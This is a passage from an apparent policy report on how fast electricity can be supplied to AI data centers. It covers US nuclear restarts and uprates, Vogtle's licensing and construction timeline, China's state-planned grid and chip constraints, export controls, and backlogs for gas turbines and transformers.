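Three closed nuclear plants are returning to service with federal help, according to *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026).

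| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Planned restart | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | End of 2026 | Rural electric cooperatives |
| Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Early 2029 | Google |

Palisades is the furthest along. The Biden administration approved a loan guarantee of up to $1.52 billion for its owner, Holtec, in 2024, and the Trump administration kept paying out the money. The NRC approved the plant's return to operating status in summer 2025, the first such approval for a reactor that was being decommissioned. Holtec had hoped to restart it by the end of that year.

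Workers at Palisades began loading fuel only in late August 2026, and they had to stop in September after one fuel assembly tilted out of position. Holtec had a special machine built in two weeks to retrieve it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hoped for a restart by the end of November, according to Arney (2026) in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. On November 30, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that the reactor had its fuel but hadn't yet reached criticality. Operators still had to test its safety systems, heat it up, connect it to the grid and raise its power in steps.

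Delays continued after regulatory approval. The plant had spent 15 months on repairs, fuel loading and tests since the NRC let it return to operating status.

Crane's owner, Constellation, received a $1 billion federal loan in November 2025. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the plant's output for 20 years, which made the restart much less risky for lenders. Few other restarts are likely, because owners have dismantled most other closed reactors or let them deteriorate too far.

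### Raising the output of running reactors

An uprate is an increase in the maximum power at which a reactor may run. Better measuring instruments can justify an increase of up to 2 percent. An increase of 20 percent may require new turbines, pumps and transformers, which crews usually install while the reactor is shut down for refueling. Those shutdowns come every 18 to 24 months, so a missed delivery can delay the extra power by more than a year.

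The target in Order 14302 of 5 GW in less than five years is more than half of the about 8 GW of uprates that the NRC has approved since the 1970s. The NRC's list of its main achievements in the first year after the orders includes no uprates, but it does include license renewals for 18 reactors with nearly 17 GW of capacity. The renewals let these reactors run for another 20 years but don't raise their output.

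Companies have announced much less than 5 GW. Constellation plans to gain 135 MW by 2029 at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois with more efficient turbines, which produce more electricity from the same heat. Vistra plans uprates of 433 MW at three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, but it doesn't expect to finish them all until 2034.

### Why a contract with an existing reactor adds no power

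If an AI company buys all the output of a 1,000 MW reactor that already runs at full power, the previous customers need 1,000 MW from somewhere else, probably from gas plants. The company can report that it uses nuclear power, but the region has no more electricity than before. Building the data center next to the reactor, under the co-location rules described earlier, may speed up its connection, but it doesn't add any electricity.

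Meta's 2025 agreement with the Clinton plant in Illinois covers 1,121 MW, of which only 30 MW comes from an uprate. In January 2026, Meta agreed to buy 2,609 MW from Vistra's plants, with 2,176 MW coming from reactors that were already running and 433 MW from planned uprates.

A contract can still preserve capacity if the plant would otherwise close. The owner of the Clinton plant nearly closed it before Illinois introduced a subsidy, and Meta's purchases begin when that subsidy ends in 2027. Microsoft's contract for power from Crane goes further by helping to restart a plant that was producing no electricity.

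### Licensing and construction at Vogtle

The order on the NRC blames slow licensing for the shortage of new plants and notes that only two reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction took far longer than licensing.

| Stage for Vogtle Unit 3 | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Application to license | March 2008 to February 2012 | 47 months |
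| License to commercial operation | February 2012 to July 2023 | 137 months |

Licensing took about a quarter of the total time. An 18-month limit on licensing would have saved 29 months, and if nothing else had changed, Unit 3 would have opened in February 2021. Unit 4 opened in April 2024. The cost of the two reactors rose from an expected $14 billion to about $35 billion.

The builders started before they had finished the detailed design. Factories delivered faulty prefabricated sections, workers had to redo large amounts of wiring, and the reactor supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

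Regulation also affected construction. The owners needed more than 100 license amendments, many for design changes. Order 14300 addresses part of this problem by making it harder for the NRC to demand changes after building starts, but a regulator can't prevent delays from poor planning or bad workmanship.

A company that applies for a large reactor in January 2027 and receives a license in 18 months could start building in July 2028. At Vogtle's pace, the plant would open in December 2039. If the builders took half as long, it would open in early 2034.

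### The Westinghouse program

In October 2025, the US government agreed to help arrange financing and permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. Westinghouse's owners, Brookfield and Cameco, agreed to give the government a share of the company's future profits above a set amount. Japan's government has also offered financing as part of its trade deal with the United States.

The Trump administration plans $17.5 billion in loans for ten new large reactors, according to *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026). That amount would have paid for only one of the two Vogtle reactors, so private investors or other public funds would have to cover most of the cost of the ten. The loans could still be valuable early on, when a developer has to order parts years before it has power to sell.

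The government's target is to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Ten Westinghouse AP1000s, the model used at Vogtle, would produce about 11 GW, but the government could meet its target without any of that capacity operating by then. Even the two half-built reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which Brookfield is considering finishing, are unlikely to open before the early 2030s.

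Order 14300 sets a long-term goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 GW. Kaufman calculates in *13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power* that this would require building about a dozen AP1000 reactors a year for 25 years.

### Fuel, forgings and crews

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the type that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for existing reactors. Many small reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), in which the share is 5 to 20 percent. Making one kilogram of HALEU at the upper end of that range takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium, compared with about 9 for ordinary fuel. Making it also takes about six times as much enrichment work.

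Utility Dive reported that Russia was the main commercial supplier of HALEU and that US law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium starting in 2028. TerraPower said in 2022 that losing Russian fuel would delay its first plant by at least two years.

Order 14299 requires the Energy Department to set aside at least 20 metric tons of HALEU for private reactors on its sites. The company Centrus has produced 900 kilograms a year in Ohio. At that rate, 20 tons would take about 22 years to make, so the department must rely largely on material it already holds. In January 2026, it also awarded $2.7 billion for new enrichment capacity, but those plants will take several years to build.

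The steel vessel around a large reactor's core is made of huge forged rings, and no American company can make the largest ones. A few companies in Japan, South Korea, China and Europe can, but they also serve other customers. A developer may have to order the parts several years before installing them. A faster license helps little if the developer can't afford to order them until it has the license.

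**Crews.** Vogtle's two new reactors employed about 9,000 workers at the peak of construction, so ten reactors peaking together would need about 45,000. Work on Unit 4 went more smoothly because many workers had learned from building Unit 3, but no new large reactor followed and the crews dispersed. China has kept its builders in practice by starting new reactors every year. Order 14302 promotes nuclear apprenticeships, but new welders and pipefitters need years of training before they can do the most demanding work.

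### Safety and independence

Critics worry that the White House has too much influence over the NRC. In a September 2026 report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group, concluded that the orders had weakened the agency's independence and its power to oversee the industry, partly because it must now submit its rules to the White House. Trump also fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

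Murphy reports that Nieh rejected the criticism, saying the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions. That is a reasonable defense of individual licenses, but it doesn't address who controls the rules those licenses depend on. White House review can also slow reform. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), one NRC rule, on credit ratings, had been under White House review for 358 days by September 1.

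The sharpest scientific dispute is about radiation limits. The NRC bases its rules on a model in which any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Order 14300 says this model lacks a sound scientific basis and tells the agency to reconsider it. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model, and a 2006 National Academies review also supported it. Researchers have to extrapolate from higher doses because any extra cancers at very low doses are too few to measure reliably. Higher limits might reduce shielding and operating costs, but they would do little to speed up plants due by 2030.

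Safety concerns have also arisen at Palisades, where the NRC let the reactor's restart continue despite findings about safety in the work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*). Supporters of the agency can point out that it has shortened its procedures without changing its licensing standards. But a serious accident or a court ruling against a rushed license could delay the industry by more time than the new deadlines save.

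### How much nuclear power could arrive by the end of 2030

The low estimate counts only the two nearest restarts and the uprates at Byron, Braidwood and Clinton. The high estimate adds the third restart and two small reactors that developers hope to have running by about the end of 2030. It also assumes Vistra finishes all its uprates four years early.

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 1,640 MW | 2,255 MW |
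| Uprates | 165 MW | 598 MW |
| Small reactors | 0 | 395 MW |
| Large reactors | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,805 MW | 3,248 MW |

The small reactors are TerraPower's 345 MW plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and Kairos Power's 50 MW Hermes 2 in Tennessee. The NRC issued Kemmerer's construction permit about two years after TerraPower applied, but the plant still needs an operating license and HALEU fuel. Either reactor could easily be delayed into 2031.

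A long delay at Crane would cut the low estimate to less than 1 GW. The high estimate would rise to about 7.7 GW if the administration achieved its full 5 GW of uprates by the end of 2030, but companies have announced only a small part of those uprates.

Running at 92 percent of maximum output, the 1.8 to 3.2 GW of nuclear capacity would supply an average of 1.7 to 3 GW. Even if all of it went to data centers, that would cover 3 to 6 percent of the 52 GW increase in their average draw that the Berkeley Lab forecast implies for 2024 to 2030. Much of Palisades' output will go to rural cooperatives instead.

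## China's state-directed power expansion

China added about 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, more than ten times as much as the United States. The Chinese government plans power plants, long-distance lines and data centers together, and state-owned companies build most of the large plants and nearly all the lines. Electricity therefore seldom delays AI data centers in China. Chinese AI companies are instead short of advanced chips, and US export rules limit how many they can buy or rent.

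### Who decides what to build

China sets national goals in five-year plans. The current plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for large wind and solar bases in the north, more nuclear plants on the coast and new power lines between regions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, works with the National Energy Administration (NEA), which it oversees, to turn these goals into project lists and provincial targets. Provinces approve most coal plants and wind farms, while solar farms usually only have to register. The central government decides on nuclear plants and lines that cross provincial borders.

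State Grid and two smaller state-owned companies run nearly all of China's power grid, and the five largest power producers are also state-owned. These companies can accept lower returns than private investors would. The three grid companies made a profit of 155 billion yuan on revenue of 4.95 trillion yuan in 2025, or about 3 percent, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), a translated summary of the China Electricity Council's annual report. State banks lend to these companies at low interest rates because they expect the government to support them if they get into trouble. Large power companies spent 4.7 trillion yuan (about $660 billion) on generation from 2021 to 2025, 164 percent more than in the previous five years.

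Private companies also invested more than 145 billion yuan in energy in the first nine months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration (2026).

### Which steps of a US project this removes

| Step in the United States | Usual practice in China |
|---|---|
| States and utilities negotiate over which lines to build and who pays | Central planners choose the lines between provinces, and regulators set the charges |
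| A power plant waits for a connection study | Grid companies plan the connection of a large wind or solar base along with the base itself |
| A line builder negotiates with landowners or takes them to court | Local governments assign the land and pay compensation |
| Lenders wait for permits and customer contracts | State banks can lend on the strength of the national plan |
| Voters or lawsuits can stop an approved project | Projects need an environmental review, but residents can rarely block a national priority |

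If enough power plants already existed and planners had finished the 24 months of study and agreement before the developer in the first section's example applied, the data center would open in month 36 instead of month 60, one month after its building was finished.

Planning still takes time in China, but much of it happens before a particular customer needs the power. For example, a line from Shaanxi to Anhui was in the plan for 2021 to 2025. Wang (2026) reported in *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that construction began in March 2024 and the line opened in 2026. By comparison, New England Clean Energy Connect needed about 39 months of work.

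State direction can also cause shortages. In September 2021, about 20 provinces rationed electricity, largely because the government had capped power prices while coal prices soared. Many plants lost money on every unit they sold, so they ran less. The government then loosened the price limits and approved many more coal plants.

### How much China has added

| | China, 2025 | China, January to October 2026 | United States, 2025 |
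|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | About 130 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | About 70 GW | Included in the next row |
| Other sources | About 116 GW, mostly coal and gas | About 70 GW | 11 GW, including wind |
| Total without batteries | 550 GW | About 270 GW | 38 GW |

The Chinese figures for 2025 come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) and the China Electricity Council. The 2026 figures are the growth in total capacity since the end of 2025, based on NEA data in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). China counts batteries separately and added 62 GW of them in 2025, compared with 15 GW in the United States. The US figures leave out small rooftop panels, which are common in both countries.

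China's additions of generating capacity have slowed in 2026. Developers had hurried to finish wind and solar farms before June 2025, when China stopped guaranteeing prices for power from new ones. The China Electricity Council now expects a little over 350 GW of new capacity in 2026, according to National Business Daily's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). That is still about four times the record 86 GW that US developers planned for the year.

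The official target for 2030 is at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar. China had about 2,040 GW by the end of October 2026, so it needs to add about 180 GW a year, less than half of what it built in 2025.

China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the Electricity Council. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reports 9,716 TWh because it counts only larger companies. The US power sector will generate about 4,390 TWh in 2026, according to a federal forecast that EconoTimes reported on December 2, 2026. China's output grew by 488 TWh in 2025, about two and a half times what all US data centers used in 2024.

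The two countries are much closer in grid spending. China invested 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) in 2025, while major US utilities spent about $79 billion on transmission and distribution in 2023. But China builds more lines for its money. *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026) reports that China finished 47,529 kilometers of lines at 220 kV or above in 2025. That is about 29,500 miles, or about three times the recent US average of 9,400 circuit-miles a year, though the two counts may not cover the same voltages.

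Grid spending continued to rise in 2026. Lin (2026) reports in *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* that it reached 459.4 billion yuan in the first nine months and that investment in 1,000 kV lines more than tripled. Wang gives a higher figure for the same months, more than 600 billion yuan, probably because that figure covers all the grid companies' fixed assets.

### Why a gigawatt of solar yields less energy

A power plant's capacity is the most it can produce at one moment. The energy it delivers in a year also depends on how much it runs:

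energy in TWh = capacity in GW × equivalent hours at full power ÷ 1,000

| Source in China | Equivalent full-power hours a year | Energy from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7,858 | 7.9 TWh |
| Coal | About 3,900 | 3.9 TWh |
| Solar | About 1,100 | 1.1 TWh |

The nuclear figure is the 2025 average in World Energy's *PK of Capacity Factors of China's Nuclear Power Units in 2025* (2026). Solar panels produce nothing at night and less in winter or under clouds. Coal plants could run far more than they do, but grid operators increasingly use them to fill in for wind and solar. Judging by official output figures, coal plants ran at about 44 percent of their maximum output in the first nine months of 2026.

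The 315 GW of solar panels that China added in 2025 will produce about 350 TWh a year, as much as 44 GW of nuclear plants and nearly half the output of the US nuclear fleet. Low output per gigawatt also explains why wind and solar made up 47 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of that year's output (China's State Council, 2026).

The difference between total and effective capacity matters most when demand peaks. In February 2026, the China Electricity Council expected more than 400 GW of new plants that year but only about 100 GW of new effective capacity, roughly equal to the growth in peak demand (Liao, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). China's margin at peak hours is therefore growing much more slowly than its total capacity. The Council still expects some areas to run short at those hours if a severe cold spell coincides with tight fuel supplies.

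But the average Chinese power plant ran for 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. Capacity grew by 11.2 percent in the year to September, while demand grew by only 3.9 percent in the first nine months.

### How much power Chinese computing will need

Wang reports that the NEA expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6 percent of national demand. This is an average draw of 91 GW, more than the 74 GW that the Berkeley Lab forecast implies for US data centers that year.

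Other forecasts are much lower. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that Chinese data centers' annual electricity use will grow by about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030, to about 280 TWh. The NEA probably counts more kinds of facilities. Its forecast of growth of more than 100 TWh a year implies a 2025 starting point of 300 TWh or less, while the international estimate for 2024 is about 104 TWh.

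Even the higher forecast looks manageable, because an extra 100 TWh a year is about a fifth of the growth in China's total generation in 2025. According to ruima's *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, the investment bank Macquarie estimated that China's AI will need 1 to 5 percent as much power by 2030 as the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent in the United States. The Chinese percentage depends on comparing computing's needs with plant capacity. In energy terms, the NEA's forecast of at least 500 TWh of growth equals about 18 percent of the increase in China's electricity use from 2020 to 2025. That share is much larger, but the power system can still supply it.

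### East Data, West Computing

China's customers and software companies are concentrated on the east coast, while much of its cheap land, wind and sunshine is in the west and north. In February 2022, the government launched a plan called East Data, West Computing to move computing toward the power. The plan named eight national hubs, four of them in or near major population centers: the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou.

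Moving data is usually cheaper than moving power, but distance adds delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a request sent 2,000 kilometers takes at least 10 milliseconds to arrive, and the reply takes at least another 10. Network equipment and indirect routes add more. The government aimed for delays of no more than 20 milliseconds between hubs by the end of 2025.

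A delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. AI training needs little contact with users, so it is even better suited to the west, as long as the chips that work together are on one site. Financial trading, online games and factory control are harder to move, so a western data center can have plenty of power and still lack suitable customers.

**Idle data centers.** Local governments competed to host data centers, and many approved them before finding customers. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited estimates in two Chinese news outlets that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Demand has risen quickly since then. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, nearly doubled its daily AI processing between May and September 2025,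 according to ruima.

China can have idle data centers and a chip shortage at the same time because many of the idle centers have older chips, or mixtures of chips that don't work well together. A company training a large model needs tens of thousands of matching advanced chips with fast connections.

### Ultra-high-voltage lines

The government also sends power from the west and north to existing customers in the east, mainly over ultra-high-voltage lines, which use direct current at 800 kV or more, or alternating current at 1,000 kV. A typical direct-current line carries about 8 GW over 1,000 kilometers or more. ruima reports that in the United States, even a 765 kV line with two circuits carries only about 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

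China had 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines in operation by September 2026. Wang gives their capacity as more than 340 GW. That total probably includes other west-to-east lines, because 25 lines would have to average nearly 14 GW each to reach it, and the largest line of this type carries only 12 GW.

Transmission lines between China's regions together carried 998 TWh in 2025, an average of 114 GW. Direct-current lines delivered only about 52 percent of the energy they could have carried, partly because wind and solar output varies. Planners therefore often pair a new line with coal plants at its western end. Provinces at the eastern end may also prefer to buy from their own plants, which pay local taxes and employ local people.

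**Wasted wind and solar power.** Where power lines are full or local demand is low, grid operators tell wind and solar farms to produce less. This curtailment wasted about 6 percent of their potential output in the first half of 2025. At that rate, China would have lost about 150 TWh over the year, more than the NEA expects computing to add to electricity demand each year. But a data center can't rely on this power, because most of it is available only on sunny or windy days in certain provinces.

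Batteries can move some of this electricity to other hours. According to the NEA, China's batteries and other new storage could hold 435 gigawatt-hours by September 2026, and their power capacity had grown 63 percent in a year. A full charge would supply the average computing load forecast for 2030 for a little under five hours.

### Green power and cheaper electricity

In December 2023, the government set a target for new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. A data center can meet much of this target by buying certificates or signing contracts with distant wind and solar farms. The electricity it uses may still come partly from coal, which produced 49 percent of China's electricity in the first nine months of 2026. Huang and colleagues warn that growth in coastal data centers may increase coal generation unless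 coastal regions build more renewable power.

Since May 2025, national rules have also encouraged companies to connect to a wind or solar farm by a dedicated line. The farm must generally send at least 60 percent of its output to the company and meet at least 30 percent of the company's demand. By September 2026, 24 provinces had published supporting rules, but Wang counts only 12 approved projects for computing. Most data centers still depend mainly on the public grid.

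Some provinces offer a larger incentive. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. Data centers using foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, didn't qualify. The subsidies brought prices below 0.4 yuan (about 5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to ruima. The average for US industry is about 9.1 cents.

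The discounts help pay for the extra power that Chinese chips need. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system does about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but uses 3.9 times as much power. It therefore needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. Combining this with the difference in prices gives:

relative electricity cost = 2.3 × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) = 1.4

Even with the discount, the Chinese system's electricity costs about 40 percent more for the same computing. The gap in electricity use is smaller against older products. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

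A company can usually afford this penalty, because the equipment costs much more than the electricity. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a site drawing 1 GW all year would pay 3.5 billion yuan, or about $490 million, for electricity. Subsidies can make a company's Chinese chips cheaper to run, but they don't increase the number of chips produced.

### The shortage of chips and memory

Nvidia has its best chips made in Taiwan on equipment that Chinese factories can't buy. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which uses older equipment and has to discard more faulty chips. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese alternatives are one to two generations behind the most advanced foreign products.

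Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. A US export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million processor dies across its AI range. A die is one piece of finished silicon, and a 910C contains two.

It also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The number of complete chips is therefore limited by whichever part runs out first:

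complete 910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8)

With 1.6 million dies, Huawei could make 800,000 chips, but these would need 6.4 million memory stacks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei had bought foreign memory before the United States restricted it, and could make more chips while that stock lasted. After that, another processor factory would add few chips unless memory production also grew.

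Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, make AI chips, but they compete for the same factories and memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2 percent as much in 2027, because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

These chips need very little of China's power. A CloudMatrix system with 384 chips draws about 560 kilowatts, so 800,000 chips would use about 1.2 GW before cooling. In 2025, China added more generating capacity than that on an average day.

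### What US export rules have changed

| Date | US rule | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for the most advanced AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the slower H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter performance limits | The H800 needed a license, and Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lost legal access to the best foreign memory |
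| April 2025 | Licenses for the H20 | Nvidia's sales stopped until the government reversed course that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the more powerful H200 | Exports became possible, but China required its own approval |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing to Chinese companies | Renting computing abroad became harder |

The rules slowed Chinese companies but did not stop them. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) recount that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted toward methods that need less computing.

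China's policy now also limits its supply of AI chips. Graylin reports that Chinese companies needed approval to buy H200s even after Washington allowed the sales, and that by the spring of 2026 the US Commerce Secretary had indicated that none had been sold. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. These policies guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers but leave AI companies with less computing in the meantime.

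Chinese companies had also been using Nvidia chips without bringing them into China, by renting them in overseas data centers. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses this route. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes the new license requirement. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

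How much the rule reduces supply will depend on enforcement, since a Chinese company can rent computing through an intermediary and a data center may not know who its final customer is. China's power system can't make up for lost supply, because a chip in Malaysia runs on Malaysian electricity and moving its work to China requires another chip there.

### Will abundant power decide the competition?

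Graylin argues that chip restrictions alone can't offset China's advantages in electricity, robots and widespread use of AI. He points out that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had narrowed from more than a year to two or three months despite years of controls. He thinks putting good models to work across the economy matters more than reaching a particular level of AI first. On that view, China can accept less efficient chips, run them on plentiful power and improve them over time, while the United States waits years for new power lines.

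A data center needs both power and chips. Based on the comparison between CloudMatrix and Nvidia's system, matching the computing of a 1 GW site that holds about 330,000 Blackwell chips would take roughly a million Huawei 910Cs and 2.3 GW of power. China could easily supply the power, but that many chips is more than Huawei's entire planned production for 2026 and far more than CXMT's memory could support.

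The narrow gap between models is also weaker evidence for the power argument than it seems. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, and other labs rented Nvidia chips abroad. Their success shows that Chinese researchers use scarce computing well, but not that extra electricity replaced advanced chips. Graylin's case is stronger for everyday use of AI, where small, efficient models can run on weaker chips, although serving hundreds of millions of people still takes a great many of those chips.

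The power argument could become right by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows fast enough. If Huawei makes enough chips to use 1.2 GW in 2026 and output then doubles every year, China would have added chips drawing about 37 GW by the end of 2030. If those chips still needed 2.3 times as much power as American ones for the same computing, they would match about 16 GW of US capacity, far below the more than 50 GW that EPRI projected for US AI.

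If output tripled every year instead, the total would reach about 145 GW, equivalent to about 63 GW of US capacity. That total would exceed the average draw the NEA expects for all computing in 2030, so China's ability to build power plants quickly would start to matter a great deal. Tripling output four years in a row would require large advances in memory and chipmaking equipment, and nothing in the 2025 estimates suggests that China was close to them.

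Chip imports could change the balance much sooner. A million H200s in China would need only about 1.5 GW if they used as much power per chip as xAI's first Memphis site, and the grid could supply that almost immediately. The US would have to keep granting export licenses, and China would have to let its companies buy the chips.

A severe power shortage in the United States would help China less directly. Unused Nvidia chips would more likely go to data centers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia than to China, as long as the export rules stay in place. The American lead would shrink, but Chinese companies wouldn't gain any computing capacity.

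## Equipment, chips and skilled labor

Chip production sets the limit on AI computing in China, and factory output also limits projects in the United States once they have their permits. A developer with a site, an air permit and a grid agreement still has to wait for turbines, transformers, chips and electricians. Governments can help pay for more of all four, but most factories that companies decide to build now will open too late to add much before 2031.

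### Gas turbines

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. The table combines figures from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) and *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Maker | Orders in hand | Annual output | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW in October 2026, including reservations | About 20 GW | 30 GW a year in 2030, depending on future orders |
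| Siemens Energy | 69 GW in August 2026 | 15 to 16 GW | Capacity for 15 more turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW in August 2026, large turbines only | None given | Double its 2024 capacity |

GE Vernova's gas turbine orders and reservations have nearly doubled in a year, from 62 GW in October 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), and now equal about six years of output. In July 2026, the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). By late October, it had sold several slots for 2032. Some earlier slots may remain, since its chief executive said in the summer that 2031 was only a little more than half full.

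*Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports a shorter wait for Siemens Energy turbines, of three years or more. A turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive at the end of 2029 at the earliest. If installation took six months, as in the first section's example, it could produce power by mid-2030. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years across turbine models, which would push delivery of most new orders past 2030.

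A drop in AI spending would free only some of these turbines. Ehsan reports that about 80 percent of GE Vernova's gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers. Siemens Energy depends more on AI, but it still expects a global gas turbine market of 70 to 80 GW a year without data centers and 110 to 120 GW with them, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

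Turbine makers have a reason to expand slowly. The United States built more than 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005, as CSIS notes, and then demand collapsed. GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017. Mitsubishi's finance chief said in August that doubling capacity didn't mean the company would immediately try to double its orders. Siemens Energy's executives are more confident and think high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

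Buyers compete by paying more. GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than those from 2025, and Siemens Energy says customers will pay extra for faster delivery. AI companies can usually afford these prices, so a small utility may lose its place in line to them.

### Transformers and circuit breakers

A power plant needs large transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and a data center's substation needs others to lower it again. A transformer rated at 160 megavolt-amperes can carry about 150 MW, so a 1 GW campus needs at least seven of that size, plus spares. Manufacturers design most large units for a particular site, so they are hard to swap between projects.

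The wait times below come mainly from *Making the connection* (2025) and an earlier survey, both by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The figure for the largest transformers comes from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

| Equipment | Wait | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Transformers for power plants, average | 143 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 |
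| Largest power transformers | 3 to 5 years | 2026 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers, average | 151 weeks | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 |

Waits for transformers have hardly changed since mid-2025. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), published in November, gives an average of 2.5 years (130 weeks). The figure for circuit breakers, which cut off the current when a fault occurs, is old, but Newkirk and colleagues still list breakers among the equipment with backlogs of several years. Some switchgear makers have sold nearly all their output through 2028.

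Demand for electrical equipment has grown much faster than the capacity to manufacture it. POWER Magazine reports that between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose 274 percent for power plant transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Data centers made up less than 2 percent of the US electrical equipment market in 2020 and could account for up to 40 percent if their growth accelerates, according to Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026).

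Several manufacturers are expanding in the United States, which now imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers:

- Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant for large transformers in South Boston, Virginia. It should open in the second half of 2028, according to Behr (2025), in *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*.
- The same company plans a $528 million plant in Mississippi for small and medium-sized power transformers, with production from 2029, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*.
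- Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030.
- Hitachi Energy (2024) announced a $60 million project to double its output of high-voltage breakers and switchgear in Pennsylvania.

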